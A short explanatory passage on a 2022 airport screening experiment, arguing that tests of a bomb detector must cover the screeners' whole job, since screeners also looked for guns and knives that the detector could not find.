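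The 2022 experiment shows why the test cases must cover the operator's whole job. Screeners using the detector found fewer bombs than it had marked, so the airport would have done better on bombs by following the detector. But the screeners were also looking for guns and knives, which the detector was not designed to find. If the airport had tested only bombs and then removed the screeners, nobody would have been checking for guns or knives.
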